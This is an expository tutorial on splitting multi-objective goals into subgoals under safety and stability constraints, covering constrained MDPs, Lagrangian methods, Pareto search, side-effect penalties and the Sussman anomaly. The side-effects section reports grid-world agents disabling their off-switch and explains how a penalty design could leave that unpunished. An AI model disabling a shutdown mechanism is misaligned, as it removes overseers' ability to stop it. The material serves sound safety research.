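# Splitting a goal with several objectives into subgoals while keeping safety and stability constraints

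## Why subgoals can be safe one by one and unsafe together

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an agent is a system that chooses one action after another to bring about some outcome. When the outcome is many steps away, designers usually have the agent work through subgoals, which are nearer targets on the way to the final goal. For example, a robot fetching a parcel first drives to the right shelf, then grips the box, then drives to the packing table. Three fields have worked on how to choose subgoals. Classical planning searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known start to a stated goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a machine towards a target and holding it there.

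Most practical tasks have several objectives, which are quantities the agent should improve, such as speed or output. They also have constraints, which the plan must meet no matter how much it improves the objectives. A constraint often covers the whole plan, such as a limit on total energy, while a subgoal covers only part of it. An agent can therefore pass a safety check at every subgoal and still break the constraint.

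### Three legs on one battery

A delivery robot has 15 units of charge and a route with three legs. It must finish the route with at least 3 units to reach its charging dock, so it can use up to 12 on the route. It can drive each leg fast, taking 4 minutes and using 5 units, or slowly, taking 7 minutes and using 3 units. The order of fast and slow legs doesn't affect the total time or charge used, so there are four cases, from no fast legs to three.

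| Fast legs | Minutes | Charge used | Charge left | Keeps the reserve of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 9 | 6 | yes |
| 1 | 18 | 11 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 0 | no |

At most one fast leg is feasible, and the best plan takes 18 minutes and 11 units.

The same job can be split between two levels of the agent. The upper level picks the subgoals, which here are the delivery points, and gives them to the lower level one at a time. The lower level chooses the speed, and its only instruction is to reach the next point as quickly as possible without emptying the battery. It drives the first leg fast and arrives with 10 units, then drives the second leg fast and arrives with 5. On the third leg, driving fast would empty the battery and driving slowly would leave 2 units, so neither speed keeps the reserve.

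The robot's mistake is taking leg two fast, although the failure only appears on leg three. After the fast first leg, it had 10 units left and could still have finished properly by taking the last two legs slowly, which would have used 6 units and left 4. After the second fast leg, both speeds fail on leg three, so an engineer who looked only at that leg would find nothing wrong with the robot's choice of speed.

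Requiring the robot to end each leg with at least 3 units in reserve doesn't solve the problem. The robot ends leg one with 10 units and leg two with 5, so it passes both checks. But at the end of leg two it needs 6 units: 3 for the dock and 3 for the last leg, which is the least that leg can use. With fewer than 6, the robot is not in a recoverable state, meaning one from which some course of action still keeps every constraint. A planner that works only on the next point has no access to this figure, because it depends on the leg still to come.

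Larger systems fail in the same way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, describes long tasks in which an early planning error spreads across subtasks and becomes apparent only when recovery is difficult or impossible. It also describes components that pass verification individually but fail together because their assumptions are incompatible. The robot's checks have this problem because each one assumes that the remaining charge is available for its own leg.

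### Keeping reward and cost in separate accounts

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state, a description of its situation, and takes an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Control engineers call a policy a controller (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*).

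The delivery robot's state has to include its charge as well as its position. A robot that tracked only its position could follow a fixed list of speeds, but it could not slow down in response to a leg that used more charge than usual.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs to this model. A cost here is a measured harm or use of a resource, and its limit is the most that the whole plan may incur. (Control papers often use "cost" for the main quantity to minimise, which is reward with its sign reversed. The two uses are easy to mix up.) Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the problem in its usual form:

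$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i, \quad i=1,\dots,m$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $c_i$ is the $i$-th cost and $d_i$ is its limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many runs. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and costs. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward among the policies whose expected total costs each stay within their limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this differs from subtracting penalties from the reward, which amounts to a weighted sum. In a CMDP, a policy that exceeds a limit is ruled out, however high its reward.

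In the robot's version, the reward is minus the number of minutes, and the only cost is charge, with a limit of 12. Even in a problem this small, the formula can be misleading in two places.

If an engineer sets the discount factor to 0.9 per leg out of habit, the plan "fast, fast, slow" has a discounted battery use of 5 + 4.5 + 2.43 = 11.93 units. That is under the limit of 12, so the plan passes, but the battery loses 13 units. A limit on a physical quantity needs an undiscounted sum, and Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) use one in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. One of their motivating examples is a cleaning robot that must keep enough charge to return to its dock.

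Limiting only the average use is the more serious problem. Each fast leg saves 3 minutes and uses 2 extra units, so an expected limit of 12 allows an average of one and a half fast legs per run. A robot can achieve that by tossing a coin before it sets off and taking one fast leg on heads and two on tails. It then averages 16.5 minutes and exactly 12 units. No policy that respects the expected limit is faster on average, so the coin toss is an optimal solution of the CMDP. But the robot breaks the reserve whenever it takes two fast legs, which is on half of all runs, and no operator would accept that.

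So a CMDP solved correctly can still give an unsafe robot. Kushwaha and Biron say that a limit on expected cost is weaker than a requirement that holds at every step, and is also different from a cap on the probability of ever leaving the safe states. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the formula keeps the average cost down over many runs but does not rule out overheating in a single run. Lu and colleagues, who worry about an electric car being stranded on a motorway, replace the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. The worst half of the coin-tossing robot's runs use 13 units each, so its policy breaks a CVaR limit of 12 on that half.

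### Two things called stability

Stability is a separate demand from any of these limits, and the word has two meanings that papers on subgoals don't always keep apart.

In control theory, a system is stable if it returns to its operating range after a disturbance and stays there. Vernade and colleagues call a system stable around a target state if paths that start near the target remain near it, and asymptotically stable if those paths also converge to it. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the controller runs. In a simple enough model of a robot in a corridor, it might be the squared distance from the centre line. If someone bumps the robot away from the line, this quantity jumps, and the controller then brings it back down.

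*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats stability and constraint satisfaction as distinct properties of a controlled system. The delivery robot can hold the centre line perfectly on all three legs and still break its charge limit by finishing with 2 units, or it can stay well within that limit while weaving from wall to wall.

The other meaning of stability concerns learning. Training is stable when the policy settles instead of changing sharply from one update to the next. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) offers "stable subgoal selection" in roughly this sense. It gives the upper level an extra reward for subgoals whose results it can predict, which steadies a policy that otherwise learns from rare and late feedback. *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) applies Lyapunov's method to the learning algorithm itself,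 and contrasts this with earlier work on controlling external processes. But stable training can still converge on a policy that drives two fast legs.

### What each level has to work with

The robot example uses the standard two-level arrangement in hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits long tasks into shorter ones. *Learning from Observation* (2025) outlines a version in which the upper level's action is to choose a goal state, and the lower level then tries to reach it. The upper level gets positive feedback if the chosen state contributed to the whole task, and the lower level gets feedback when it reaches that state. Neither level's feedback accounts for the battery unless a designer includes it.

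Putting it there is difficult, as Lu and colleagues explain for agents that learn at both levels. The upper level would have to set a cost limit for each call to the lower level and keep the combined cost of all the calls within the total. The lower level would have to perform well under any limit it received. Lu and colleagues judged that existing results in constrained reinforcement learning could not achieve either. There are several ways to divide the robot's 12 units among its legs, and the choice affects both speed and safety.

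Checking that each subgoal is in a safe place may not be enough either. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the upper level uses a model that predicts whether a proposed subgoal is a safe place to be. In the experiments, the upper level could still learn to pick points that were inside safe regions but behind an obstacle, where the lower level could not feasibly reach them. The check did not cover the route to the subgoal, much as the robot's check of each leg did not cover the remaining legs.

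### Why agents use subgoals anyway

The delivery robot could plan without subgoals. It chooses between two speeds on each of the three legs of its route, which makes eight plans, and a computer can check all eight against the full constraint. A more distant goal makes checking every plan impractical, because two choices at each of 150 steps make more than 10<sup>45</sup> plans.

Learning alone doesn't solve this problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave standard algorithms up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four methods solved all four test tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest, in which a robot arm moves a set of cubes one after another. Much larger neural networks didn't fix this. Park and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the way many such algorithms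 learn. Each estimate of future reward builds on the estimate for a later step, so errors accumulate over a long task. Methods that shortened the distance over which errors could accumulate did much better. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) identifies a further problem for policies that take the goal as an input. The further away the goal is, the less information it carries about what to do now, and the policy comes to rely on incidental features of the state. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists other benefits of subgoals: better exploration, easier credit assignment (working out which of many actions earned a reward) and skills that carry over to new tasks.

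Cheng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how much difference subgoals make to a planner. Their main test was PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher must slide a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. The planner uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the scene will look like after a series of actions. The base planner draws 300 random action sequences, predicts with the world model where each one leads, and keeps those that end closest to the final goal. It then draws new sequences around those, for 30 rounds in all.

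SAGE changes the base planner in two ways. It generates a subgoal, a prediction of how the scene should look 15 to 25 steps from now, and scores action sequences against it. It also replaces the random starting sequences with ones that a second network proposes for the subgoal. These changes raised the success rate from 89.3% to 94.0% when the goal was 25 steps away, and from 4.7% to 64.7% when it was 150 steps away.

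Because SAGE also changes how actions are proposed, that comparison alone doesn't show how much the subgoals help. At 25 steps SAGE uses no subgoal, so its small lead there comes from the better proposals. Cheng and colleagues also tested the parts separately at 150 steps. Random proposals scored against a subgoal reached 58.7%, while proposals made for the subgoal but scored against the final goal reached only 6.7%. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from scoring against a nearby target. This makes sense for the task because the pusher often has to go round to the other side of the block first, which brings the block no closer to its final position and so scores poorly against the final goal.

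Each of these figures comes from 150 trials. The size of the gain depends on the world model. With a second world model, SAGE succeeded in only 8.7% of PushT trials at 150 steps, compared with 1.3% for the base planner. A trial counted as a success if the block ended up in the right place, with no limit on costs along the way.

Shorter subgoals did better still. In a smaller comparison of 50 trials at 150 steps, a schedule with six 25-step stretches succeeded 48% of the time and a schedule with ten 15-step stretches succeeded 60% of the time, though the shorter stretches also gave the planner more observations and more computing. A designer who cares about success will be drawn towards the finer split, but it raises the number of handovers from five to nine. A single handover was enough for the delivery robot to lose its reserve, when it arrived with 5 units instead of 6.

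## Deciding which objectives are goals and which are constraints

The delivery robot example started with minutes already set as the objective and the reserve of 3 units as a constraint. Someone has to decide which is which before choosing any subgoals, and a mistake in that decision affects all of them.

For example, a warehouse robot might spend its shift delivering parcels and keeping the aisles clear. Its designer scores three plans from 0 to 10 on each job. The plan that does both jobs scores below 5 on each because the robot loses time switching between them.

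| Plan | Deliveries | Clear aisles |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver only | 10 | 0 |
| Clear only | 0 | 10 |
| Do both | 4 | 4 |

### Four ways to choose

The usual form of scalarisation, which means turning several objectives into one number, is a weighted sum that multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It works best when the objectives trade off at a known rate. If a minute of delay costs the warehouse 50 cents and a unit of charge costs 10 cents, adding them up in cents loses nothing. A single number also suits standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which take one reward. A weighted sum is harder to use when nobody knows the rate. Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy* that small changes in the weights can produce different behaviour, which makes tuning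 them by hand brittle.

With a strict priority order, the designer compares plans on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. This suits cases where no amount of one thing makes up for another, as when a faster delivery would injure a worker. But fine-grained scores seldom tie exactly, so the lower objectives rarely affect the choice. A robot that puts deliveries first would choose a plan that scores 10 on deliveries and 0 on the next objective over one that scores 9.9 and 10. The designer can reduce this problem by treating close scores as ties.

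A threshold turns an objective into a constraint by setting the minimum or maximum acceptable value. Thresholds work best when there is a reason for the number, as with the 3 units the delivery robot needs to reach its dock. But doing better than the threshold doesn't count in a plan's favor, and a threshold that is too demanding rules out every plan. If the warehouse required at least 5 on both jobs, none of the three plans would qualify.

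The designer can also put off the choice by keeping the whole Pareto front, which is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three of the robot's plans are on the front. Keeping the whole front makes sense when preferences are unclear or likely to change, for instance if deliveries matter more in December. It takes more computing, and somebody still has to pick a plan eventually.

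### Why no weights select the balanced plan

Suppose the manager looks for weights that will make the robot do both jobs. With a weight of $w$ on deliveries and $1-w$ on clear aisles, delivering all day scores $10w$, clearing all day scores $10(1-w)$, and doing both scores $4w+4(1-w)=4$. Whatever $w$ is, the larger of the first two scores is at least 5, so doing both never scores highest. As the manager lowers the weight on deliveries, the robot switches at $w=0.5$ from delivering all day to clearing all day.

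Setting a minimum average score for each job doesn't ensure that both jobs get done in every shift. Suppose the manager requires an average of at least 3 on both jobs and writes this as a CMDP. As with the battery limit, the robot can meet the requirement by tossing a coin at the start of each shift to decide whether to deliver all day or clear all day. It then averages 5 on each job, more than the 4 it would get from doing both, but it scores 0 on one of the jobs in every shift. If the manager instead requires at least 3 on both jobs in each shift, only the plan that does both meets the requirement.

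### On average, in every run or at every moment

Even the balanced plan can fail if a rule has to hold at every moment, such as keeping a fire exit clear. The robot might deliver all morning and clear the aisles in the afternoon, which scores 4 for the shift but leaves the exit blocked until noon.

"At least 3 on each job" becomes a constraint only once the designer says whether it must hold on average, in every run or at every moment. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, sort constraints in a similar way. In the table below, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $d$ is the limit and $\varepsilon$ is a small probability. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives a constraint on every run.

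| When the constraint holds | Form | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| On average over runs | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t\big]\le d$ | Single runs far over the limit |
| In all but a few runs | $P\big(\sum_t c_t>d\big)\le\varepsilon$ | Any excess, however large, in those few runs |
| At every moment | $c_t\le d$ for every $t$ | Small costs that add up to a large total |

Under the limit in the middle row, the delivery robot can save time by using up its whole reserve. Suppose its operator lets it break the reserve on one run in ten. Its fastest policy is to take one fast leg on nine runs and three on the tenth, which averages 17.4 minutes and ends the tenth run with an empty battery. Taking only two fast legs on that run would average 17.7 minutes. A CVaR limit would also count how far the robot goes into its reserve.

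A rule that applies at every moment can still be less strict than one that doesn't. Driving fast uses 1.25 units a minute, so a cap of 1.5 units a minute would let the robot drive three legs fast and empty its battery. The operator would do better to require that the charge never fall below 3. The robot doesn't recharge on its route, so if the charge is at least 3 at the end, it was at least 3 throughout.

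Some rules that must hold at every moment, such as a speed limit, are easy to check. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez add that others have no accurate formula, so the agent has to learn a function that predicts whether an action is acceptable in a given state. Errors in that function make the rule less reliable.

### How the Lagrangian method sets the weights

A popular way to solve a CMDP is to go back to a weighted sum but let training find the weights. The Lagrangian method charges the policy for exceeding each limit:

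$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{i}\lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ are the CMDP's expected totals for reward and for cost $i$, whose limit is $d_i$. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the price of one unit of that cost. Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy at the current prices, and then the algorithm adjusts each price:

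$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while charge use is over its limit and falls while it is under. The designer only has to state the limit, without guessing how many minutes a unit of charge is worth.

Adjusting $\lambda$ during training can fail, as the delivery robot shows. Driving a leg fast saves 3 minutes but uses 2 extra units, so it is worthwhile only if $2\lambda$ is less than 3. The best policy therefore takes all three legs fast when $\lambda$ is below 1.5 and all three slowly when it is above 1.5. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.2. The robot drives fast and uses 15 units, which is 3 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.6. After three such rounds $\lambda$ is 1.8. The robot now drives slowly and uses 9 units, so $\lambda$ drops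 to 1.2 and the robot drives fast again. From then on it alternates between the two policies. Its average use is exactly 12 units, but it empties the battery on every other run and never settles on the correct plan of one fast leg.

A policy that learns gradually doesn't flip like this, but its cost can still swing. The multiplier accumulates past excess, so it keeps rising while the cost is over the limit and peaks when the cost falls back to it. The policy then keeps becoming more cautious until the multiplier has had time to fall. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel report swings or overshoot in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. If an engineer stops training when a swing has taken the cost over the limit, the final policy breaks the limit.

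Their remedy, which comes from control engineering, adds one term to the multiplier for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. The first term damped the swings. Raising the multiplier's learning rate also shrank and eventually removed them. But according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a multiplier that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly cautious. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a newer controller that estimates the disturbances affecting the cost and compensates for them. It reduced oscillation further in simulation but has not yet been tested on real robots.

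Constraints on every state are harder still, because each state may need its own multiplier. A neural network then has to supply the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this makes the swings worse. The network can spread a large multiplier from a hazard to safe states nearby, and updating the network's parameters doesn't produce the intended change in the multipliers.

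Al Ozaibi and colleagues tested the damped update on a simulated point that crosses a corridor of slowly moving obstacles. Their upper level also changes the weights on the objectives during a run. They set a limit of 2 collisions per 1,000-step episode. In only three training runs, collisions often spiked above 2 before they switched the limit on. Afterwards, collisions settled below 2 and the reward for reaching goals fell. A limit of 2 collisions per episode would be the wrong kind of constraint for a warehouse with people in it.

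### Keeping several candidates until the end

Both fixed weights and multipliers commit the search to one ranking of plans at a time. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead tested keeping every undominated candidate during the search. Its agents use language models to plan trips in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests with limits on budget, dates and transport. *MOAE* scores each complete attempt on how well the plan meets the request, how well the agent used its search tools, and how much it risked letting untrusted text in the search results influence it.

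MOAE makes seven attempts per request. After the first, it runs two rounds of three, and each attempt in a round aims to improve one of the scores. It keeps the undominated attempts as starting points for the next round. The designer's preferences decide the outcome only at the end, when MOAE drops any attempt that is worse than the first on the task or on risk and ranks the rest by tool use, then risk, then the task. Risk affects this ranking only when attempts tie exactly on tool use, which is rare, so most of the protection against risk comes from dropping attempts that are riskier than the first.

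The results below are for Gemma-4-31B, one of the three language models. Higher is better for the first two scores, and lower is better for risk.

| Method | Task | Tool use | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 |
| Weighted sum, half on the task | 0.814 | 0.968 | 0.236 |
| Weighted sum, half on safety | 0.742 | 0.958 | 0.142 |
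| MOAE, final choice | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |
| MOAE, best candidate for the task | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 |
| MOAE, safest candidate | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 |

Putting half the weight on safety left the agent slightly worse at the task than a single attempt with no search. MOAE's final choice beat equal weights on the task and matched them on risk. The last three rows come from the same search, so a designer who later decides that risk matters more can choose again without repeating it. On the other two models, MOAE again beat equal weights on the task and on tool use. Its risk was much lower on one (0.179 against 0.280) and slightly higher on the other (0.400 against 0.391).

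Keeping the undominated attempts accounts for only part of the improvement. When Jiang and colleagues removed the archive of these attempts, the gain on the task over a single attempt fell from 0.096 to 0.087 and the reduction in risk fell from 0.096 to 0.079. Removing the targeted revisions lowered those figures more, to 0.044 and 0.055. Several confidence intervals overlap in their analysis of the search, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim to beat every possible weighting. The search also used about seven times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as a single attempt. An agent can redraft a travel plan seven times before anyone books a ticket, but a robot would need a good simulator to redraft a route that way.

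One of the rival methods in their comparison, MOCHA-Select, combines scores without adding them up. It ranks a candidate $c$ by its largest weighted shortfall from the best score seen on any objective:

$$D(c)=\max_j\; w_j\,\big(u_j^{*}-u_j(c)\big)$$

Here $u_j(c)$ is the candidate's score on objective $j$, $u_j^{*}$ is the best score so far, and $w_j$ is the weight. With equal weights of one half, the warehouse robot's two single-job plans each have a shortfall of 5, while the plan that does both jobs has a shortfall of 3 and is selected. So a single number can select the balanced plan, provided it isn't a sum. On Gemma, MOCHA-Select ended with lower risk than MOAE's final choice (0.193) and a lower task score (0.817).

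### Quantities with a right amount

For some quantities, more is better only up to a point. A robot carrying medicine might have to keep it between 2 and 8 °C. If the designer simply rewards cold, the robot freezes the medicine, and language-model agents can make the same kind of mistake. A better approach is to define a cost as the distance outside the range:

$$c(x)=\max(0,\;2-x,\;x-8)$$

The penalty is zero between 2 and 8 °C, so cooling the medicine further has no benefit and the robot can work on the delivery instead.

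The designer should average how far the temperature is outside the allowed range at each moment, rather than the temperature itself, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose medicine that must stay between 2 and 8 °C spends half the trip at −5 °C and half at 15 °C. Its average temperature is 5 °C, which is within the range, but it is 7 degrees outside the range the whole time. Even a limit on the average distance outside the range would allow a short freeze, so medicine that freezing ruins needs a constraint at every moment.

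Jiang and colleagues use a one-sided version in their score for tool use. An agent planning a three-day trip can take 24 actions without a penalty for length. The penalty then grows with each extra action and reaches its maximum at 30. If every action carried a penalty, the agent could raise its score by skipping searches it needed.

### Harms that nobody listed

All of these methods need the designer to list what matters, and nobody can list everything a robot might break. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a penalty that doesn't need the list. They reasoned that a damaging action usually changes how well the agent could do other jobs afterwards. A robot that smashes a machine can no longer use it to make anything. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent auxiliary rewards that stand for other jobs and penalises it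 for changing how well it could do them.

Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary job $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did that job as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then learns from this adjusted reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

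Suppose two auxiliary jobs are worth 6 and 4 if the robot waits. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the robot can't get it out again, leaves the first at 6 and cuts the second to 0. The change is 4 out of a total of 10, so with $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot loses about 0.27 in reward. Walking round the crate is the better choice if it delays the robot only slightly.

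The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent can do no jobs once it is switched off, so disabling its off-switch would raise all its auxiliary values. If the formula penalised only losses, the agent could do this without penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An AUP agent that could plan ahead with a perfect model got the best outcome in all five worlds. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that AUP avoided many side effects in more complex simulations with a single random auxiliary reward.

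Besides the work of computing the auxiliary values, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists two difficulties with AUP: there is no principled way to set $\lambda$ and no guarantee on how often harm occurs. The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and every auxiliary job with it, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task that way. AUP is also a weighted sum, so a large enough reward can outweigh any side effect. A designer who can name a harm in advance should therefore make it a constraint and use the penalty for other side effects.

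### Small harms at every subgoal

Side effects can also add up across subgoals, as battery use did. If the designer allows each subgoal 1 unit of harm, measured from the state in which it starts, ten subgoals can cause 10 units, even if the whole plan should cause no more than 4. Similarly, if each of ten subgoals may use up 10% of what is left, as little as 35% can remain at the end.

This objection is correct about allowances, but it applies only partly to AUP, which also measures harm anew at every step. AUP has no free allowance, so the penalty for ten equal harms is roughly ten times the penalty for one, ignoring discounting and changes in the scaling term. But AUP sets no limit on total harm, so the agent will cause all ten if each subgoal's reward exceeds the penalty for its harm.

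Delayed harm is a bigger problem. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does so at the first step, a one-step comparison with waiting shows almost no difference, because the agent could still have disabled the switch at the second. With one auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, and a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would make it 250. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing predicted outcomes several steps later.

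That repair can fail with subgoals if the lower level considers effects only up to the end of its current subgoal. For example, a robot might open a cold-store door on its way to a shelf and reach the shelf before anything thaws. The next subgoal starts with the door open, and doing nothing would leave it open, so the robot receives no penalty for the food that spoils.

Measuring everything from the start of the plan causes different errors. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted. The agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken if the agent had not acted. Another agent compared the world with how it was at the start, and blocked a pallet that was already moving independently of the agent.

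A running total avoids the problem with allowances without changing the comparison. The agent still measures harm at each step, but it adds up the results and keeps the sum within one limit for the whole plan. It still has to predict past the end of the subgoal to count delayed harm. And if the limit is 4 and each of the ten subgoals needs 1 unit, the agent reaches the limit after the fourth and cannot complete the other six.

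## Choosing and ordering subgoals that do not undo one another

Reaching one subgoal may undo another, even when they share no budget. The agent then has to repeat some of its work or can't finish at all. Whether this happens depends on which subgoals the upper level chooses, how it orders them and how precisely it describes them.

### The Sussman anomaly

Gerald Sussman described the best-known example in the 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. The agent has to build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of that block. Many planners of the time finished one subgoal before starting the next, and the table shows what happens if such a planner takes the shortest route to each of the two subgoals here.

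| Move | "A on B" first | "B on C" first | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table (undoes "B on C") | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table (undoes "A on B") | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table (undoes "A on B") | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

Starting with "A on B" puts A on top of B, so A has to come off again before B can go onto C. Starting with "B on C" leaves A under both of the other blocks. The three-move plan avoids both problems by interrupting one subgoal to work on the other. It moves C off A to prepare for "A on B", then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

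The two orders fail for different reasons. *An analysis of conjunctive-goal planning* (1986), a thesis on goals with several parts, treats the possible states as points on a graph, joined by the agent's actions. The states that satisfy a subgoal may form several disconnected pieces of the graph. A is on B in three arrangements of the blocks, with C on the table, on top of A or underneath B. The last is the finished tower, which the agent can't reach from the other two without lifting A off B, so reaching "A on B" before "B on C" never works.

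Three arrangements also satisfy "B on C", with A on the table, on B, or under C. One move finishes the tower when A is on the table, but when A is under C, the agent has to take B off C again. The agent can therefore start with "B on C" only if it first takes C off A, and the shortest route to "B on C" skips that step because the subgoal doesn't mention A. If the upper level sets the subgoal "B on C, with C on the table" instead, the agent can achieve it and then put A on B without undoing anything.

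The thesis assumes that the agent can reverse every action. In that case, a bad order only adds moves. But an agent that can break things or run out of fuel may be unable to recover from one.

### How much the order matters

In 1987 Richard Korf classified sets of subgoals as independent, serialisable or non-serialisable, according to how much their order matters. In 1994 Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld divided the serialisable sets into those where any order works and those where a good order is hard to find.

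| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Work on one subgoal has no effect on the others | Switching on two lamps with separate switches |
| Trivially serialisable | The agent can take the subgoals in any order without undoing one | Fetching two parcels one at a time |
| Laboriously serialisable | Some orders work, but few of them | Filling a dead-end aisle with ten pallets, each with its own place |
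| Non-serialisable | No order is sure to work | "A on B" and "B on C" in the Sussman anomaly |

Where the robot leaves the first parcel affects how far it drives for the second, so the two deliveries aren't independent, but neither undoes the other. The dead-end aisle is one pallet wide, so the robot has to start with the pallet for the far end and work outwards. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders works, so a planner that tries orders at random will almost certainly fail. The blocks are non-serialisable because even the better order can fail, depending on how the agent reaches "B on C".

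Whether subgoals are trivially serialisable also depends on the planner. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines trivial serialisability relative to a class of plans: every plan in the class for one subgoal must be extendable to a plan for both. A planner that can only add moves to the end of a plan can't extend "move B onto C" without undoing it. A partial-order planner, which leaves the order of two steps open until it needs to be fixed, can insert "move C to the table" before that move and "move A onto B" after it. These flexible plans take more work to check, so the advice is to pick the planner that commits to as much as possible while most problems remain trivially serialisable.

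An agent that carries out each subgoal before planning the next can't insert an action before those it has already taken, so it can only add actions to the end of its plan. Ordering the subgoals correctly and describing each one fully therefore matter more for a robot that works this way than for a planner that completes the whole plan before acting.

### Protecting what earlier steps achieved

Sussman's planner, HACKER, had a mechanism called Protection, which Tate (1975) describes as recording the goals already achieved and checking for actions that would violate them. In the blocks problem, it would flag lifting A off B. Tate (1974) used such conflicts to guide the search. His planner first tried to achieve the goals in the order given, and tried interleaving them only after finding a contradiction. Each goal had a holding period during which it was supposed to stay true. If it did not,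 the planner used the violation to identify the steps that needed rearranging. It therefore did not have to consider every possible interleaving, of which usually only a few are relevant.

Achieving one subgoal can destroy the result of another, which is sometimes called subgoal annihilation. Rieger and London (1977) made protecting subgoals a topic of its own in *Subgoal Protection and Unraveling During Plan Synthesis*.

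Later planners protect intermediate results as well as goals. If one step makes a condition true and a later step needs it, the planner protects the condition between the two. It also protects a condition that holds at the start until the step that needs it. Any other step is a threat if it makes the condition false and could fall inside that interval. The planner can remove the threat by moving the step before the interval or after it. If it can do neither, it has to choose a different step.

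For the blocks, this is enough to find the right order. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it.

| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | C clear | A clear, C on the table | C on A |
| B onto C | B clear, C clear | B on C | C clear |
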